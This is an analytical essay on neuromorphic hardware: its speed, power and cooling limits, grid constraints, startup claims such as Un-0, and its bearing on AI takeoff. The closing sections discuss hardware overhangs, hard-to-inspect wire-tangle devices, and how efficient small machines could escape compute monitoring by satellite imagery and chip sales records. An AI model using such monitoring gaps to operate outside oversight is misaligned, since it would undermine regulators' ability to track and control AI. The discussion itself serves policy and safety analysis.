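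His argument is weaker for sparse networks. At 0.7 spikes per neuron per second, a brain with 10^14 synapses uses only about 35 terabytes of 4-bit weights each second, which two Rubin GPUs could read. The 205 GPUs therefore have enough bandwidth, in theory, to run such a network over 100 times as fast as a brain. But GPUs read scattered weights inefficiently, and the Fudan team's simulation ran much slower than real time even with many more GPUs, though older ones. Better software might speed up such simulations, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

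It also matters whether one fast mind is worth more than many copies. Cannell himself thinks copies are almost as good for training, because they can gather experience in parallel. A thousand copies would collect 20 years of experience in about a week. They are much less useful for a long proof or a plan in which each decision depends on the one before. They also start with the same weights, so they are likely to share blind spots.

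### How fast language models already run

People talk at nearly 7 tokens a second, by Olin-Ammentorp's figures. Providers of the largest language models commonly give each user on the order of 100 tokens a second, about 15 times as fast. IBM's 16-card NorthPole system gave each user over 1,000 tokens a second, or 150 times the speed of speech, though with a much smaller model. Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips also keep weights in on-chip memory, has advertised more than 1,000 tokens a second on some much larger models.

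These speeds don't contradict Cannell, because today's models are much smaller than a brain by his measure. A model with a trillion weights has one weight for every hundred synapses in a brain, and many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Cannell accepted that GPUs could run smaller language models perhaps 10,000 times as fast as a brain, but mainly in training. In training, a model can process every word of a text at once because the text is already known, but when it writes new text it has to finish each token before starting the next.

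The NorthPole and Cerebras chips also support his view that a single chain of thought runs fast because memory sits beside the arithmetic circuits. But if a trillion weights are enough for a very capable AI, chips like these could provide much of the speed without imitating neurons.

None of these systems reaches 1,000 times the speed of speech, which would be about 6,700 tokens a second. Speech is also a poor measure of thought, and a model's speed relative to a person depends on which human activity it replaces. At 100 tokens a second, a model that generates 15 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer would deliver finished text about as fast as a person talks. But in the earlier example, a person spent five hours on a report that took a model 30,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would finish that report in five minutes, 60 times as fast as the person.

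### The power cost of speed

A machine that used the same energy per operation as a brain but did 1,000 times as many operations a second would need 1,000 times the power, or 20 kilowatts instead of 20 watts. The next table assumes that it also has a brain's volume, about 1.3 litres.

| Speed (brain = 1) | Power | Heat per cubic centimetre | Time to think for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
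| 1 | 20 W | 0.015 W | 1 year |
| 10 | 200 W | 0.15 W | 37 days |
| 100 | 2 kW | 1.5 W | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 20 kW | 15 W | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 200 kW | 150 W | 53 minutes |

The energy used for each thought stays the same. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 20-kilowatt machine would use $2 of electricity an hour and do 1,000 hours of thinking in that time. One of Cannell's critics argued that electricity is less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so AI developers will pay for extra power to get more speed. Cannell replied that GPUs use up their high clock speeds simulating a large circuit piece by piece, so extra power lets them run more copies of an AI but doesn't make each copy think faster.

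Energy per operation would change somewhat with speed. Running a chip faster spreads its fixed power over more operations, which lowers the energy per operation. But making transistors switch faster usually takes a higher voltage, and a 20% higher voltage raises the energy of each switch by 44%.

Getting the heat out is harder than paying for it. For a solid ball that produces heat evenly, the centre is hotter than the surface by

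ΔT = q × R² / (6k)

where q is the heat per unit of volume, R the radius and k the material's ability to conduct heat. A 1.3-litre ball of pure silicon producing 20 kilowatts would be about 80 °C hotter at its centre than at its surface. A real stack of chips contains insulation and bonding layers that conduct heat much less well. If it conducted a tenth as well as silicon, the difference would be nearly 800 °C, which would destroy the chips.

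Engineers would therefore have to pump a coolant through the stack. A modest flow of ten litres of water a minute could carry away 20 kilowatts while warming by about 29 °C. The channels would make the machine bigger than a brain, but cooling alone doesn't rule out a thousandfold speedup if the machine is as efficient as a brain.

No existing machine is as efficient as a brain. The 780 Hala Points needed for 10^14 synapses would draw up to 2 megawatts, and the links between their chips would limit their speed. If each neuron fired only 0.7 times a second and the earlier assumptions about spike traffic otherwise held, the links could carry the spikes of a brain-sized network at no more than about eight times biological speed. A machine as efficient as a brain would need only 160 watts to run that fast.

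### Signal delay and waiting for the world

Electrical signals travel fast enough for a machine that fills a building to run at 1,000 times the speed of a brain. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain, it would have to cross the machine in 10 microseconds, which is long enough to travel about 2 kilometres through a cable. At a million times the speed, the limit would shrink to about 2 metres. In practice, switches and routers cause more delay than distance. If a language model spread over many chips had to exchange results 120 times for each token, and each exchange took 5 microseconds, the exchanges alone would take 0.6 milliseconds per token. That would limit the model to about 1,700 tokens a second, however fast its chips were.

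A fast mind would also spend much of its time waiting. To an AI thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person, a five-second pause in a conversation would be like 83 minutes, and a one-day laboratory experiment like almost three years. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a 40-hour research project includes 20 hours of waiting for experiments, the same AI would still need 20 hours and 72 seconds.

BrainScaleS has this problem in an extreme form. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), its circuits can't slow down enough to interact with their surroundings in real time. A robot controlled by such a chip would either send information too slowly for the chip's neurons or need a slower system in between.

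One remedy is to speed up the environment too. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) presents three examples in which both the artificial nervous system and its environment run several orders of magnitude faster than their biological counterparts. An AI could work this way on mathematics, games and some software, where everything it needs can run inside a computer. It couldn't work this way with a growing cell culture or a person considering a contract, unless a simulation could predict the result accurately enough to replace them.

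## Would it bring advanced AI sooner or make its arrival more abrupt?

Neuromorphic hardware would bring advanced AI sooner only if it became good at training or running large models before conventional chips produced advanced AI. That looks unlikely. A brain-scale machine that runs on 20 watts is probably decades away, and nobody seems to have trained a leading AI model on spiking chips. A big gain in efficiency would still be valuable while electricity limits the growth of AI. Such a gain might also make AI's arrival more abrupt, mainly if millions of suitable machines were already in use when the right software appeared.

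### Is electricity holding AI back?

The largest AI data centre can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Better chips explain only part of this growth. Judging by NVIDIA's H100 and Rubin GPUs, chip efficiency seems to double about every 2.25 years, or rise 1.4-fold a year. The remaining 2.4-fold increase has to come mostly from more chips drawing more power.

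Power grids are struggling to keep up with demand from data centres. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres' electricity use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI sites causing about three-quarters of the increase. The agency tracks 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when construction ends. Plans in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and the agency doesn't expect companies to build all of them.

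Naveen Rao, who runs the brain-inspired chip startup Unconventional AI, makes the stronger claim that energy is the fundamental constraint and that raising electricity production by 10 to 20% takes 20 years, as quoted in 최 (2026), *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’*. Rao has a commercial interest in this claim, and data centres need a much smaller increase worldwide. The IEA expects them to add another 120 gigawatts before 2030, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. That is little more than 1% of the world's generating capacity, which 최 puts at roughly 9,000 gigawatts. The shortage is mainly of grid connections and equipment where companies want to build.

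### Scarce power or scarce money

Efficiency is worth far more to a company that can't get more power than to one that can. OpenAI's Stargate programme has about seven gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of over $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026), or roughly $57 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is about $11 billion a year. Running a gigawatt of capacity on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds only $0.9 billion a year, or 7% of the combined annual cost. A chip that cost as much as a GPU but used no electricity would therefore save its owner about 7%, plus any savings on cooling and power equipment.

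A company limited to one gigawatt of power could do ten times as much computing with chips that were ten times as efficient, if it could buy enough of them. But advanced chip packaging and memory chips are also bottlenecks, according to the IEA.

Current neuromorphic designs would save electricity but make the chip shortage worse, because they need much more silicon to hold a model. One copy of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights fits in the fast memory of four Rubin GPUs. The same copy would need nearly 60,000 Loihi 2 chips, with a total area of 1.8 square metres, or about 26 full silicon wafers. Denser memory could reduce the amount of silicon needed.

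### How many years could efficiency save?

If computing power alone set the date of advanced AI, a one-time gain in efficiency would bring that date forward by

years saved = T × log₂(G)

where G is the gain and T is the time computing capacity normally takes to double. With T at seven months, a tenfold gain saves almost two years and a thousandfold gain almost six. Both figures are generous, because they assume that developers can use the whole gain for training and that data and ideas keep pace.

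The hardware also has to arrive before advanced AI does in order to speed it up. Suppose a machine 1,000 times as efficient goes on sale in 2040. If AI would have matched people in 2035 without it, the machine comes too late to change that date. If AI would otherwise have matched people in 2050, the machine might bring the date forward to 2044.

An exascale desktop computer is unlikely before the late 2030s, and a 20-watt version is unlikely before 2045. In 2022 Cannell extrapolated the growth in training computation and expected AI roughly as capable as people to arrive between 2026 and 2032. Even if that forecast was ten years too early, conventional chips would probably reach that level before a 20-watt machine did.

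Neuromorphic chips could help AI development sooner if they made existing models cheaper to run. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding their successes, and most of that work is running the model. A chip that can run models but not train them could therefore still make this stage cheaper. It would also let companies run more copies of a finished model, including copies that do AI research.

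Low-power chips could also spread capable AI into robots and personal devices, but the spiking chips in products so far do much simpler jobs. Cox describes a doorbell in which Innatera's Pulsar chip uses radar to tell people from pets and moving bushes. The camera stays off until a person appears, which extends battery life from three months to 18, by the company's figures. Capable AI may well spread into small machines without spiking chips, because makers of conventional low-power chips are already competing to supply robots. *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge* (Dina, 2026) describes one such company, which makes chips for robots, drones and cars and plans new hardware for 2028.

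### Why GPUs are hard to displace

The leading AI systems of 2026 run on GPUs and on similar accelerators that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google's and Amazon's chips show that newcomers can enter the market, but both do the same dense arithmetic as a GPU, so developers can move their models to them without inventing a new kind of network. To use a spiking chip, developers need a new kind of network, new training methods and new software all at once.

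It also has far less money behind it. KSL's *Exclusive-Sequoia-backed chip startup Nuvacore raising funds at about a $2.5 billion valuation* gives totals for investment in chip startups of every kind, most of which don't imitate neurons:

| Spending or investment | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | $413 billion | Quartz |
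| The same, projected | 2026 | $600 billion to $700 billion | Quartz |
| All semiconductor startups | 2025 | $12.2 billion | KSL |
| All semiconductor startups | January to May 2026 | $10.7 billion | KSL |
| Unconventional AI | December 2025 | $475 million | 최 |
| SiMa.ai | September 2026 | $150 million | Dina |

In 2025 the four cloud companies spent as much every ten hours as Unconventional AI raised in its first round. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because most of the cloud companies' money buys buildings and finished equipment, while a startup's money pays for design. But their equipment purchases finance the next generation of GPUs, and every GPU sold gives programmers another reason to write software for GPUs.

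AI has started to strengthen this loop. OpenAI reports that its models improved AMD's flagship GPU designs by up to 14% in power, performance and area, which it equates to about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. The figures are OpenAI's own, and 14% is a modest gain, but a neuromorphic chip has to beat the GPUs available when it launches, which will have improved since its design began.

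Makers of conventional chips are pursuing similar energy savings. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) describes a programmable Dutch chip that does not use spikes and ran a complete language model in the laboratory. EUCLYD plans a rack that would do about 10^18 low-precision operations a second on 125 kilowatts, with full production in 2028.

EUCLYD's first chip uses 4.1 picojoules to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. If each multiply-add counts as two operations, the planned rack would do about 1.3 x 10^17 multiply-adds a second at medium precision, which would take 525 kilowatts at the first chip's efficiency. The rack would get down to 125 kilowatts only if newer transistors cut the energy per multiply-add to below 1 picojoule, as EUCLYD expects. Rubin already uses about 0.9 picojoules for 16-bit numbers by NVIDIA's rating, so EUCLYD's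 claimed hundredfold advantage must come largely from something other than arithmetic, presumably from moving less data, and nobody has measured the advantage on a full rack.

### What Unconventional AI has shown

Unconventional AI is probably the best-funded attempt to replace GPUs with something closer to a brain. The company aims to cut AI's energy use 1,000-fold by using a circuit's physics to compute, much as Mead proposed. In June 2026 it released Un-0, a set of image generators based on oscillators, devices that repeat a signal at regular intervals.

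The models follow a standard description of how oscillators fall into step, the Kuramoto model:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σ Kᵢⱼ × sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is oscillator i's phase (its position in its cycle), ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. If two oscillators have the same natural speed and one is a quarter of a cycle ahead, a positive K slows that one down and speeds the other up until they move together, while a negative K makes them drift to opposite points in the cycle. In a large network, these strengths act like weights and determine the pattern the phases settle into. In Unconventional AI's *Un-0*, the model starts from random phases, lets them evolve, and decodes the resulting pattern into an image.

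The results are respectable but small in scale. The images measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. *Naveen Rao’s startup launches oscillator-based AI model Un-0* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a score of 6.74 for the larger size on a test of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. It compares this with early mainstream image generators. The biggest version has 322 million parameters, and none of the models handles language.

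The oscillators were also simulated. Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, reports between 1,024 and 16,384 of them, all in software, so an ordinary computer had to calculate every step that a physical circuit would perform by itself. Un-0 therefore shows that networks of this kind can learn a task, but not that they save energy. The Next Web called the thousandfold figure a theoretical projection.

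The company has since moved on to hardware. In October, CNA's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* reported that it had made its first test chip and nearly finished a second. Rao had expected three years of research and five years to a product, and he credited AI tools for the faster pace. The company has published no efficiency measurements for either chip. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* describes the technology as 1,000 times more efficient than NVIDIA's, but quotes Rao as saying only that the company is "chasing" such a gain.

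A thousandfold improvement on Rubin's energy efficiency would mean about 0.05 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, roughly a quarter of the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for ordinary digital transistors. An analogue circuit might get below that limit, but the stacked flash chip from IBM and Micron is still thousands of times above 0.05 femtojoules.

Rao's experience with AI tools suggests that if AI keeps shortening chip design, advanced AI may bring neuromorphic hardware sooner, rather than the other way round.

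### Cannell's takeoff argument

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a 2022 essay, Cannell tied the speed of takeoff to the brain's efficiency.

If the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limits on computing allow, engineers who had matched its efficiency could still double it 20 times. That would take 31 years at the historical rate, but AI systems doing the engineering might do it in a few. Better hardware alone would then carry AI far beyond people. If the brain is instead within a factor of ten of the limits, as Cannell believes, only about three doublings would remain after parity. Takeoff would then be slower, because hardware would have little room left to improve.

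The physics behind his premise is disputed, but the inference has a problem even if he is right, because it assumes that matching a person takes hardware as efficient as a brain. Rubin GPUs are about 240 times less efficient than the estimated limit for ordinary transistors. If an AI matched people on those GPUs, hardware efficiency could still double nearly eight times before reaching that limit, however efficient the brain was.

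Cannell's own figures make this plausible. In his example of 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 copies of one mind, each copy would use a kilowatt of power, which he said made it about 100 times less efficient than a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy would cost 10 cents an hour. He agreed that this cost hardly matters next to the price of human labour, and that the main thing missing was knowledge of the right algorithms.

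Growth after parity also has other sources. The number of copies that an AI company can run is

copies = P × e / c

where P is its power supply in watts, e is the number of operations per joule, and c is the number of operations per second that one copy needs. Cannell's argument limits only e. At a kilowatt per copy, a gigawatt site could run a million copies. If the company raised its power supply 2.4-fold over the next year, and better software cut c to a quarter, it could run nearly ten million on equally efficient chips. The fourfold software gain is only an assumption for illustration, but the growth in power is close to what the largest sites have achieved.

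Better algorithms could also make each copy smarter. A reader of Cannell's essay asked whether the same argument would show that animal brains are close to the physical limits. If they are, efficiency per operation can't explain why humans, but not mice, build computers. Cannell attributes the difference to larger brains and longer learning, helped by language and culture. But AI developers can pay for larger systems and more training without improving efficiency.

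The remaining disagreement is about c. Cannell thinks it unlikely that any system could do everything a brain does on ordinary hardware with far less energy, partly because artificial networks that match parts of the brain seem to need about as much computing as those parts do. His critics answer that evolution could find only methods that work on slow neurons. A method that needed 1,000 sequential steps to recognize an image would take ten seconds in a brain that manages 100 steps a second, so evolution would not have kept it, however few operations it used. A chip could run those steps in a few millionths of a second. No one has yet proved or ruled out that such a shortcut to general intelligence exists.

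If brains are near the limits of energy efficiency, one of three sources of rapid growth, more efficient hardware, will run out early. The other two will last for as long as companies can find more power and better software.

### When would there be a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is computing power already in place that new software could exploit at once. It builds up when people install machines for one purpose and someone later finds a much better use for them. Efficient chips alone don't create an overhang. If developers use each new chip as it arrives, AI improves step by step with the hardware.

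Cheap low-power machines could make the arrival of advanced AI more abrupt. If 100 million home robots each had a 20-watt chip that did 10^15 operations a second to see and move, together they would do 10^23. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100 GPUs by the end of 2025, which comes to about 4 x 10^22 8-bit operations a second. The robots would have about 2.5 times that computing power. If 10^15 operations a second is enough to match a person, as Carlsmith thinks more likely than not, a software update might turn every robot into a capable worker within days.

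Three conditions would have to hold. The chips would need enough memory for the new model's weights, which is the hardest requirement for a small device. They would also need to be flexible enough to run a kind of network they weren't designed for, and efficient chips are often less flexible. Finally, their owners or manufacturer would have to allow the change. Even then, the robots would be poorly suited to training an AI, though good for running one, because home internet connections are far too slow for the constant exchange of data that training involves.

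By the same arithmetic, GPUs may already have created an overhang. At 10^15 operations per second per copy, the H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 40 million copies of a human-level AI, if the copies shared weights and there was enough memory. Those chips are being used for other work, but their owners could switch them to a more valuable program very quickly.

New hardware could also slow a takeoff. If the first human-level AI ran only on a new type of chip, its owners would have to wait for factories to make more chips. EUCLYD got its first chip in 2026 and expects full production in 2028, even with Samsung, an established manufacturer, making the silicon. An AI might shorten the design stage, but manufacturing, packaging and testing would still take time. Advanced AI would arrive most abruptly if it came from new software that ran on hardware people already owned.

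### Hardware that is hard to inspect

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, Rager and Webster examine how self-assembling networks of tiny wires, an extreme kind of neuromorphic hardware, could affect safety. A manufacturer puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface, and the wires settle into a random tangle. Voltages form or break conducting paths where wires cross, so the tangle can change its connections and hold a short-term memory.

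Rager and Webster's first concern is interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside an AI system and why it acts as it does. In a digital network, neuromorphic or not, a researcher can read every weight exactly and rerun the same calculation. In a wire tangle, the "weights" are physical properties of thousands of junctions, and no two devices have the same layout, so understanding one would only partly help a researcher understand the next. Rager and Webster knew of no research on interpreting AI at the hardware level. They add that a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing from 2022 had only one paragraph on misaligned AI.

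They also worry about who could make the hardware. Self-assembled devices don't need the clean rooms and precise optical equipment of a chip factory, so researchers, and later hobbyists, might make them from kits. Governments would then have more trouble monitoring AI, and a reckless person could more easily build something dangerous.

This case rests on argument, and Rager and Webster acknowledge that the hardware still has far to go. They knew of no method that trains such a network purely by changing its own wires. The nearest approach uses an ordinary computer to find settings that make the device give the right answers, after which the device runs alone. Demonstrated networks recognize simple images and speech, and their memory is mostly short-term, which makes long-running plans less likely. Rager and Webster recommend paying the engineers who already build the devices to study the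 safety of the technology, which seems sensible at this stage because few other people understand it.

The interpretability problem doesn't extend to most of the neuromorphic hardware in use, because Loihi 2, SpiNNaker and Darwin Monkey are digital. Analogue chips with drifting weights are an intermediate case, since engineers can measure each weight, but only imperfectly. If every analogue chip also needed its own training, thieves couldn't simply copy a dangerous model to another machine, but safety testers couldn't assume that two machines behaved alike.

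### Would small machines escape notice?

Outsiders can find today's largest AI clusters partly because they are so big. Epoch AI looks for them in company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then studies permits and company disclosures to estimate their computing power. If new hardware did the New Carlisle cluster's work with a thousandth of the electricity, it would need about 1 megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building. It would not need new power lines or rows of cooling units that show up in satellite images.

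Even now this method misses most AI chips. The sites Epoch tracks held 5.2 million H100 equivalents in March 2026, or 26% of its estimate of the world total, though it has focused on the biggest sites and thinks it has missed few of them. Sales records from a handful of chipmakers cover much more, and they would still work for efficient chips as long as those chips came from large factories. Neither method would count hobbyists' wire tangles, if anyone learned to make them do useful work.

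Regulators would also have to decide what to count. A limit set in floating-point operations has no clear meaning for a chip that uses synaptic operations and skips most of them. Testing what a model can do avoids the problem of units, but someone has to know the model exists before testing it.

Training would probably remain the easiest stage to monitor for some time. Developers train most networks for neuromorphic chips on GPUs, so a capable model would still have to be trained on a large conventional cluster before it could run on small machines. After that, limiting large clusters would do little to control how many copies people ran.
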